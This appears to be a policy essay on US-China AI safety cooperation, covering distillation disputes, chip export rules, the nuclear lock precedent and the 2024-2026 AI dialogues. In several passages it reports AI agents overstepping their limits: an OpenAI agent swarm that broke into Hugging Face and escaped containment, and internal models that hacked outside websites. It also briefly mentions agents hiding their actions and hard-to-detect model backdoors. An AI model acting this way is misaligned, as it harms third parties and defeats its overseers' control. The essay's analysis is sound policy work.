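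Anthropic's figures have grown quickly. In February 2026 it attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic then accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, according to ThePrint, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, an average of about 1.6 million a day. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies.

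The American government has endorsed the accusations. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, that distillation was the "core" of these companies' development strategy, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

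*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation "groundless". In a post that many observers took as a statement of Beijing's conditions for talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked the United States to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". Under that distinction, distillation would count mostly as competition. Anthropic argues that it is also a security threat, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons.

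The totals are probably sound because an American company can count the traffic on its own servers, but it has to infer who sent that traffic. When OpenAI tied another campaign to people associated with Moonshot, Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the copying model improved. The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, whereas Cheung, in a study of Chinese military research, judged it important but not decisive.

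Ending safety talks would not stop distillation. A joint evaluation that put 10,000 questions to an American model would produce less than a thousandth of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, though each answer might be more valuable if the model was unreleased. But defences against distillation could interfere with safety testing. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. A Chinese safety researcher who tested an American model through an ordinary account could receive altered answers and report them as the model's real behaviour.

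### Limits that bind one side

American developers fear that an agreement would hold them to limits that their Chinese competitors ignore, but they already face a similar imbalance without one. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up an officially voluntary framework for releasing frontier models, but the government has not published its terms. The Center for American Progress describes the framework as a secret licensing system in practice and reports that it exempts Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI agreed under government pressure to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, while American customers could download Kimi K3 as soon as Moonshot published it. A joint limit could therefore put the two countries' companies on more equal terms.

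The same commitment might bind American and Chinese companies differently. An American company that broke a public commitment would risk lawsuits, congressional hearings and investigations by state attorneys general. Illinois will also require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The Chinese government can stop a company overnight, but it can also quietly let a violation continue, and foreigners would have fewer ways to find out.

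Whether an agreement would hurt or help American companies depends largely on what it limits. Suppose both countries promised to withdraw any model that proved dangerous. An American company could switch off access to a closed model within hours, but a Chinese company could not recall an open-weight model from the computers of everyone who had downloaded it. A requirement to test models before release would instead favor the American company. If a test revealed a dangerous skill, the American company could still sell access and monitor its users, while the Chinese company would have to weaken the model or keep its weights private.

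Delaying a release is expensive because models lose their advantage quickly. In early December the best open-weight model matched what a closed American model had achieved 93 days earlier. If an American company held back a new model for a month of extra testing while Chinese developers carried on, it would lose about a third of the time before an open-weight model caught up. If both sides waited a month, the company would lose a month's sales but keep the same advantage over its Chinese competitors.

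### Chip controls as part of a bargain

Chinese negotiators might ask for access to chips in return for safety commitments. The main rules in early December 2026 were as follows.

| What a Chinese company wants | American policy |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200s, or chips of similar or lower power, for use in China | Officials decide case by case, if the seller meets several conditions. |
| More powerful AI chips for use in China | Officials start from a presumption that they will refuse. |
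| Advanced AI chips for a branch or subsidiary outside China | Officials start from the same presumption. |
| Large amounts of computing power, rented from a data centre abroad | Anyone supplying the data centre with advanced American AI chips for this purpose needs a licence. |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for H200 exports to China with case-by-case review. A seller must show that exports won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The chips are made in Taiwan and shipped to China through the United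 States, which collects a 25% tariff.

Renting was the main gap in these rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world need a licence for advanced chips, but they could still rent the same chips from foreign owners. American officials suspect one such owner, Megaspeed of Singapore, of also diverting chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

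On 16 November the Commerce Department filed a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will supply "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Linked data centres count as one. Centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

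An H200 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. At 40% of full speed, they would need about ten and a half years to perform 10^26 operations and just over a year to perform 10^25. A Chinese company that stayed below the threshold could rent enough chips to serve customers or run experiments, but it could not quickly train a model on the scale of the largest American ones.

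American policy on Nvidia's H200 chip is now looser than Chinese policy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that officials had approved more than 879,000. Yet Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason. Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, leaving around 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong.

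*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes the U.S. Treasury secretary describing a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributes to its effort to build its own chips. Chinese companies might well order more if their government let them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allows each approved company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. Several large companies have obtained about 10,000 each. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H200s would take almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations, while 100,000 would take about a month.

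An offer of more H200s would therefore win little from Beijing at present. China would value newer chips, rented computing power or chipmaking machines far more, but providing them would further shrink American AI developers' lead. Such a bargain would also divide American industry. Jensen Huang, who reportedly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, had long argued for selling to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". He also warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, by contrast, says that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the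 equipment to make them.

Both positions benefit the companies that hold them. In 2026, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chip industry even after Washington had allowed the sales, which weakens part of Huang's argument. Huang's supporters can answer that Beijing had already learned from years of American controls not to depend on Nvidia.

The Trump administration has at times softened chip policy for the sake of relations with China. Trump announced the H200 sales after meeting Xi in 2025. He also suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, ABC News reports. Those decisions concerned trade and general relations, not AI safety. In November, the administration issued the new rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and he and Xi still reached an understanding on military AI later that week. Safety talks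 evidently don't always require a concession on chips, and safety sharing may work better alongside a firm chip limit.

### What companies could gain

An agreement could reduce how much an American company loses by testing a model before releasing it. Suppose an American and a Chinese company compete for contracts worth $100 million. If both release a new model immediately, each wins $50 million. If only the American company spends a month and $5 million on safety tests, it wins $20 million and keeps $15 million after paying for the tests. If an agreement requires both to test, each wins $50 million and keeps $45 million. Testing therefore costs the American company $35 million when it acts alone, but $5 million when both companies must test.

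For many contracts, though, the American company's closest competitor is another American company, and Washington could impose the same rule on both without Beijing's agreement. A Chinese commitment would help most where Chinese companies would otherwise win the business. It could also remove a political obstacle to domestic rules. In September, Bessent rejected a halt to AI development, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That objection would be much weaker if China accepted a limit.

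Fewer accidents would also reduce pressure for heavy regulation. After a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, state attorneys general opened investigations and members of Congress demanded hearings. A serious accident in China could have similar effects, since American voters would not expect the danger to stay in China. But the July accident began in an American laboratory, and no warning from China would have prevented it. Cooperation would do more to stop a Chinese laboratory from repeating the mistake. The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials begin by briefing their Chinese counterparts on the technical details of the accident. The drawback would fall on OpenAI, because the briefing would describe how its containment failed.

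Compatible standards could save companies from repeating the same tests in every country. This would matter most in places such as Singapore and Brazil, where American and Chinese developers both look for customers and a regulator might accept one agreed test from either. Chinese companies would save too. Bessent hopes the standards will be American. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) quotes his plan to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". China, which has launched its own organisation for AI governance, is unlikely to accept that as the purpose of the talks.

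Access to the Chinese market is a more distant benefit. Anthropic bars users in China, and China would apply its rules on political content to any American chatbot it admitted. The tariff cuts that the two countries were discussing in November cover about $30 billion of imports on each side, but only goods they consider non-strategic. A safety standard might remove one reason for China to exclude American models, but the political reasons would remain.

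### Can a lead buy time for safety?

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 warning that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They urged the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", or control how fast AI systems take over the work of building better ones. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist also favoured coordinating to slow development when necessary. Legality matters because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products may break American antitrust law.

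The letter did not specify a mechanism, so endorsing it committed the companies to little. The companies might also benefit from a slowdown that kept newer competitors from catching up. The signatures are still good evidence that concern is widespread among people who build AI systems and would lose something by slowing down.

Many Americans who share this concern want to keep the lead over China for the same reason. They argue that a leader can stop to test its systems without being overtaken only if it is well ahead. Amodei calls for slower development and also warns that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". The argument for keeping the lead assumes that the leader will spend the extra time on safety.

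The case of Mythos supports this argument. When Anthropic's model exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software in spring 2026, the company withheld it from general release. The Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to repair their systems and planned to do the same with smaller ones, Lawder reports. About five months later, an open-weight Chinese model was roughly as good at building exploits. If a Chinese company had published such a model first, the banks would have had no warning. But the banks used the months between the two models to defend themselves against a dangerous model, which is easier than learning to make one safe.

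The accidents of July 2026 suggest otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic were both ahead of every Chinese company when they disclosed that their internal models had hacked outside websites. They paused training on new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. Their lead let them pause briefly, but it had not made them careful enough beforehand, perhaps because they were also racing each other. A company can pause without falling behind only if the pause is shorter than its lead over its nearest competitor, and that lead may be much shorter than the U.S. lead over China.

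How long the United States could pause AI development alone without losing its lead depends on how much Chinese progress comes from American work. If the lead is L months and a share f of Chinese progress comes from the United States, Chinese companies would gain 1 − f months on American ones for each month of the pause, so the lead would last L/(1 − f) months. A three-month lead would last three months if none of China's progress came from the United States, six if half did and fifteen if four-fifths did. These figures are optimistic, because Chinese companies could keep distilling American models already on sale.

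Two positions the American government took on 8 September are in tension. The security agencies wrote that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. If so, an American pause would slow China too and would cost less than Bessent implied. Bessent suggested that Chinese companies would carry on at full speed during a pause. If he is right, they depend on American models less than the agencies believe.

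A joint pause at today's levels would preserve the American lead for as long as the pause lasted, which makes it attractive to American companies and hard for China to accept. Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Chinese negotiators would have more reason to agree if the pause began only after their laboratories had caught up, but American developers would then have given up their whole lead to get the agreement.

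## What happened when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with rivals

Nuclear weapons provide the closest precedent for giving safety technology to a rival. During the Cold War, the United States learned to make its weapons harder to steal or misuse, and then had to decide whether to share that knowledge with its rivals. American officials passed one idea to the Soviet Union and refused similar help to China and Pakistan. For a few years, they also let American weapons scientists work with Chinese counterparts on guarding nuclear material. These cases are few, but unlike the models of AI races, they show what governments did when they feared each other.

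### A lock inside the weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Soldiers can guard the weapon and load it onto an aircraft, but they can't detonate it until a higher command sends the code. The lock doesn't increase the weapon's range, accuracy or explosive power.

President John F. Kennedy wanted the locks because the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. Officials hoped to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to documents that the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published. Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, covered every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. The American armed forces had resisted the locks because a faulty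 one could leave a weapon useless in a war. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, later said that the air force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977, which would mean that the United States did not always use its own invention properly. The air force disputes his account.

Locks on American nuclear weapons could not protect Americans from an unauthorised Soviet launch, so the United States shared the idea. In December 1962 the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. He explained their purpose but not how to build one. In 1971 American officials offered the technology directly to the Soviet government, and Soviet engineers developed a similar system. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop generals from launching without permission, so it is hard to tell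 how much the American idea contributed. The idea is unlikely to have made Soviet weapons more powerful.

The United States gave more detailed help to France, an ally. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, restricted direct assistance with nuclear weapons, so the two countries used "negative guidance": French scientists described their work on locks, and the Americans told them when their approach was wrong.

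### Why China and Pakistan did not get the locks

China asked for help with PALs in 1982, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) by Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. Harold Agnew, an earlier director of the laboratory, was visiting China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen when his hosts asked him for the technology. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the treaty did not allow it, a decision Agnew thought very short-sighted.

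The Clinton administration also refused to share the locks with China, for another reason. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times report that officials feared revealing too much about American weapons. The early locks were little more than combination locks, but by then they had become much more complicated. The most advanced American type takes a twelve-digit code, disables the weapon after repeated wrong entries and helps control the size of the explosion, so explaining it fully would also mean explaining part of the warhead.

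In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China relied on strict procedures to compensate for less safe designs. Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally detonates at any single point. The Americans also suspected that Russia had already helped China with PALs. If so, the U.S. refusal to share PALs protected American secrets but did not keep the technology from China.

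The U.S. government debated sharing the locks with Pakistan at least twice, after Pakistan's first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Many government nuclear experts favoured it because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere said the treaty and American law forbade it. Others worried that sharing the locks would expose American designs or encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that could disable their weapons.

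The United States instead reportedly spent about $100 million on security around Pakistan's weapons. The aid included fences, intrusion detectors, identity checks, night-vision goggles and helicopters, according to the Center for American Progress. None of this required either country to explain how its warheads worked. American officials believe that Pakistan later built its own version of the locks.

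The law does not fully explain these refusals, since the treaty was already in force when the United States made its offer to the Soviet Union in 1971. The cases also do not prove that refusing was a mistake, because neither China nor Pakistan is known to have had an unauthorised launch. However, a risk can be serious for decades without causing a disaster.

### Simple ideas and complex know-how

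In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the outcomes differed because some technologies are much harder to transfer than others, so a government's willingness to help a rival is not enough. A rival can copy a simple technology from the idea alone. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch could prevent a weapon from arming, they could design their own.

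Complex technologies also require tacit knowledge, practical skill that experts find hard to write down and usually teach by working alongside someone. This teaching is risky for both countries. Experts who give help may reveal how their own weapons work, while those who receive it must discuss their weaknesses and may have to install equipment they can't fully inspect. Ding therefore expects rivals to share complex safety technology only if their scientists have built trust through long contact.

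Ding tests this argument by comparing four cases. In the first, the idea behind the simple early locks reached the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War. The other three involved more complex technology. American and Russian laboratories cooperated extensively after the Soviet collapse, and some of their scientists already knew each other from a 1988 experiment in which the two countries measured each other's nuclear tests. American weapons scientists had weaker ties with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan after 1998, and both efforts to share the locks failed. The United States had an interest in safe weapons in all four cases, so that interest alone can't explain why only two efforts succeeded.

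For AI, RAND similarly recommends that American experts meet Chinese ones now, even if they only restate points of agreement, because the two countries may need those relationships later. RAND also considers earlier contact important in the Soviet case, although by Ding's argument, sharing a simple idea may need less prior contact.

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of trust between scientists from those of relations between governments. Russia in the 1990s was poor and in turmoil, and American leaders feared that its weapons or nuclear material would go missing. They might have paid for better security even if the scientists had been strangers. The American and Chinese laboratories raise a further problem for Ding's theory, because their scientists came to trust each other more than their governments did.

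### What American and Chinese laboratories exchanged

Chinese scientists began visiting American nuclear laboratories in the 1970s, mainly to learn about basic physics. In 1984 the laboratories also began teaching them how to measure and keep track of nuclear material, so that nobody could steal it unnoticed. By July 1994, five Chinese specialists had completed long visits for this purpose. According to Hecker, their group laid the foundation of China's system for safeguarding nuclear material, which it first applied at two nuclear power plants.

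When Hecker first visited China in 1994, he found security at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing "lax or non-existent". He wanted American weapons laboratories to work directly with the Chinese academy that designs nuclear weapons, as they already did with Russian institutes. His proposal included basic science and the safety of the weapons. The State Department approved a narrower programme, limited at first to arms control, nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the government supervised it. Prindle (*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, 1998) adds that the United States sent no money to China and that each side had to contribute.

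The programme's main project was a demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of how to protect a room containing nuclear material. The Chinese provided the room, the material and instruments to measure it. The Americans provided sensors, a display for entry controls and alarms, and software to track the material. In another project, scientists from both countries compared ways to use weather data to trace airborne material back to its source, which can help detect a secret nuclear test.

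At a workshop in August 1997, Americans explained how their scientists help the government control nuclear exports. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to attend. The American embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

China also protected its secrets. When the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mines, the institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data could reveal how powerful past explosions had been. The two countries could still cooperate on other projects.

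China gained better ways to guard its nuclear material, which also gave Americans some protection against theft by terrorists. The contact gave Americans a rare view of China's weapons complex as well. Hecker's delegation saw primitive laboratories, some hidden in the hills. But this contact did not restrain China's weapons programme. On 7 October 1994, the week of Hecker's visit, the academy hosting him tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur to develop a new generation of warheads. Hecker did not know about the test at the time.

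### How the exchange ended

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA documents showing that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead. A House committee led by Christopher Cox investigated whether China had stolen the information from American laboratories. The Cox Report, completed in classified form in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American nuclear weapons.

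In March the New York Times reported a Chinese spying case at Los Alamos, and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the newspaper later acknowledged faults in its reporting. By then, American agencies and Congress were strongly discouraging contact with China, and the Chinese government had cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories.

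A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah also found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, and thought this had probably sped up parts of China's weapons development. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It recommended studying the value of scientific contacts before giving them up.

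The informant delivered the documents in 1995, so they could not have come from the joint projects, which began in 1997. The earlier visits remain a possible source. Lawrence Livermore, one of the participating laboratories, insisted in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) that "elaborate controls" had protected American secrets from the start. Hecker says that nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. Livermore and Hecker both had reason to defend the programme, but the advice of the Jeremiah panel, which had no such reason, supports them.

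Opponents of cooperation can also find evidence in Hecker's account. He believes Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how Americans organised weapons research, because that knowledge would stay useful longer. China's weapons academy later rebuilt itself on the American model, with computer simulations, modern experiments and its own graduate school. Hecker judges that it now competes with American laboratories in most technologies for maintaining warheads without nuclear tests.

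Much of this knowledge came from American universities and published research, and the projects on nuclear material probably contributed little. But if sharing complex technology requires years of close contact, as Ding argues, then that contact teaches a rival how the leader works. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* is more critical and attributes much of the success of China's nuclear industry to the systematic acquisition of foreign technology. Pan, who is working with Hecker on a history of civilian nuclear cooperation, argues that engagement benefited both countries.

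### Attempts to start again

In 2004 China's weapons scientists were willing to resume work with the American laboratories, but General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in the weapons programme, first wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The American official in charge of the laboratories could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the Obama administration did not meet the conditions either. Hecker learned that the Cox Report had also hurt Qian and his colleagues, because many Chinese people believed its claim that their achievements came from stolen designs.

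Cooperation continued with China's civilian nuclear agencies. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker, who had moved to Stanford University, also organised workshops with Chinese weapons scientists. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford's work with Chinese experts between 2014 and 2020, including on protection against nuclear terrorism. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang called for laboratory exchanges to resume, beginning with less sensitive work (Nextgov, *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*, 2014).

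The largest result of the civilian work was a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security outside Beijing, which the two governments agreed on in 2011. It opened in March 2016 to train people from China and the wider region. Hecker considers it one of the most modern centres of its kind, and believes that China's weapons facilities benefited from what the civilian institutes had learned. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. The center is still used for unofficial contact, and in July 2026 it hosted a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that covered topics including using AI to detect intruders at nuclear sites.

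China's weapons scientists had also been cooperating with Russian partners since at least 1993, before the American programme began, and were still doing so in 2020. Hecker found that the Russian cooperation dealt mainly with science relevant to weapons, while the Americans had concentrated on security and arms control. When the American exchange ended, China lost the partner more interested in safety.

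### Which AI safety measures resemble a lock?

Some AI safety measures are simple enough to share as ideas. For example, a company can require two people to approve any transfer of a model's parameters, or install a switch that cuts off all its agents' internet access at once. A Chinese engineer who heard about these measures could implement them without American help. The same is true of a danger threshold or a standard form for reporting an accident. American officials could describe all of these in public, as McNaughton did with the locks.

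Other measures require more experience, such as finding a few faulty tasks among thousands of training environments or working out whether an agent is hiding what it does. To teach these skills well, American engineers would probably have to examine real systems with Chinese colleagues, and each side would learn something about how the other trains its models. Ding's theory suggests that such an exchange would fail without years of contact. American and Chinese academics already have some of that contact, but company engineers who work on unreleased models have much less.

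Even a simple measure can be risky to share. Permissive action links (PALs) don't make a bomb more powerful, but telling a model to "think step by step" can make it more capable. A government therefore has to consider what else an idea could improve, as well as how easily it would spread.

Even telling a rival what doesn't work could reveal a lot. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has eight ideas for controlling an agent, and only one works. If it tested them one at a time in random order, it would need 4.5 tests on average. It could instead find the right one by asking an American expert three yes-or-no questions, each of which ruled out half of the remaining ideas. This would free time and computing power for the laboratory's other research.

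### Where the comparison fails

Kennedy had a working lock for nuclear weapons to offer, but AI developers don't yet have an equally dependable way to control their most capable systems, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed. Much of the useful cooperation would therefore be joint research, which requires more contact than describing a finished device.

The two governments also owned their nuclear weapons and controlled the laboratories that designed them, so Los Alamos did not lose customers when Chinese scientists learned to guard uranium. Most advanced AI belongs to private companies, which could lose customers by sharing their safety methods. Washington would have to persuade them to share or find a legal way to require it.

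AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons. The laboratory programme took almost four years from the State Department's approval in July 1994 to the demonstration in Beijing in June 1998. This delay did little harm, because methods for guarding nuclear material age slowly. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling at the pace METR measured in 2026, it would double 13 times in the same period. That pace may not last, but a safety technique could be out of date before the two governments agreed to share it.

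Software is also much easier to copy than hardware. A country must build and install a separate PAL for each weapon. If an American laboratory gave a safety program to a Chinese university, the PLA could have it the same day, and nobody could take it back. But Chinese engineers could search the program's source code for a hidden kill switch, while Pakistan might not have been able to check an American lock for one. A trained model would be harder to check, because inspecting its parameters might not reveal a backdoor.

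Designers put PALs deep inside the warhead so that a thief can't easily remove them, but the safeguards on an open-weight AI model are easy to remove.

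## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI since 2024

Since 2024, Washington and Beijing have publicly agreed on a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and a channel for warnings. American officials have also described an understanding on military AI. None of the public agreements includes handing over a safety technology, unlike the American offer of nuclear locks.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

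Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Their officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of North American and Oceanian affairs, led the Chinese delegation, though it also included officials from technical ministries.

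The Americans came to discuss technical risks and had said beforehand that their restrictions on technology were not negotiable. The Chinese delegation still objected to those restrictions, and the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. American specialists were unlikely to learn much about how Chinese laboratories test their models from a diplomat whose job was relations with Washington. The two sides issued separate statements and announced no joint work, and they did not meet again under Biden.

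Each country also supported the other's UN resolution on AI that year. The General Assembly adopted an American text on safe and trustworthy AI in March and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI in July. Both are nonbinding and exclude military AI.

Biden and Xi partly addressed that omission in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. Both governments included the statement in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither could later claim the other had invented it.

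The sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It doesn't define human control or mention the systems used to detect an attack. If an AI system falsely detected incoming missiles and a president ordered a nuclear strike in response, a human would have made the decision, but based on the system's error.

### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Official talks on AI resumed only after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. While the presidents were meeting, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) quotes him as saying the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". Trump and Xi also agreed that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

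On 20 September, four days before the two presidents met at the White House, Bessent and the U.S. trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not discussed. Li called the talks "not bad". Xinhua, China's state news agency, listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal.

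China's commerce ministry later described this meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The delegations were therefore better matched than in Geneva, but both were led by officials who mainly handled trade. Officials this senior can get a decision from their presidents quickly, but they are less able to settle what counts as a dangerous failure of an AI agent, and they also have tariffs to negotiate in the same talks.

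Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September that both countries should develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also called for joint action against misuse of AI and for continued human control of the technology. Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”* (2026) ("White House: Chinese and U.S. Leaders Agree to Call the Emerging Technology 'Super Intelligence'") reports these remarks and Trump's reply that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

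### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
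| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

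The two passages are the same in substance. Both governments promised only to exchange views, and neither committed to testing models, limiting them or sharing research. Bessent's protocol does not appear in either passage.

The two dates could have caused a small misunderstanding. A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Sputnik's Chinese service translated "by November" as "before November".

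The White House said that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government went on writing "AI". The two governments probably mean the same events, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But rules for the channel would still have to define those events, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Under that definition, an escaped agent of the kind that exists today might not count as an "SI incident".

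Two days later a foreign journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Beijing had come to accept the American approach. China had long argued for a broad international system that included ethical rules, while the new arrangement covered only safety and warnings between two countries. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) ("China's Foreign Ministry on the China-U.S. AI Dialogue Mechanism") reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly, but said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the Americans.

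The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They have not said whether they would use that military line or the AI channel if a military drone malfunctioned.

### Letting laboratories police themselves

Washington had also considered giving companies a larger role. Stanciuc cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that American officials planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The laboratories would largely police themselves, watching for misuse of their own models and warning one another without waiting for a regulator. That suits Trump, who opposes strong regulation of AI.

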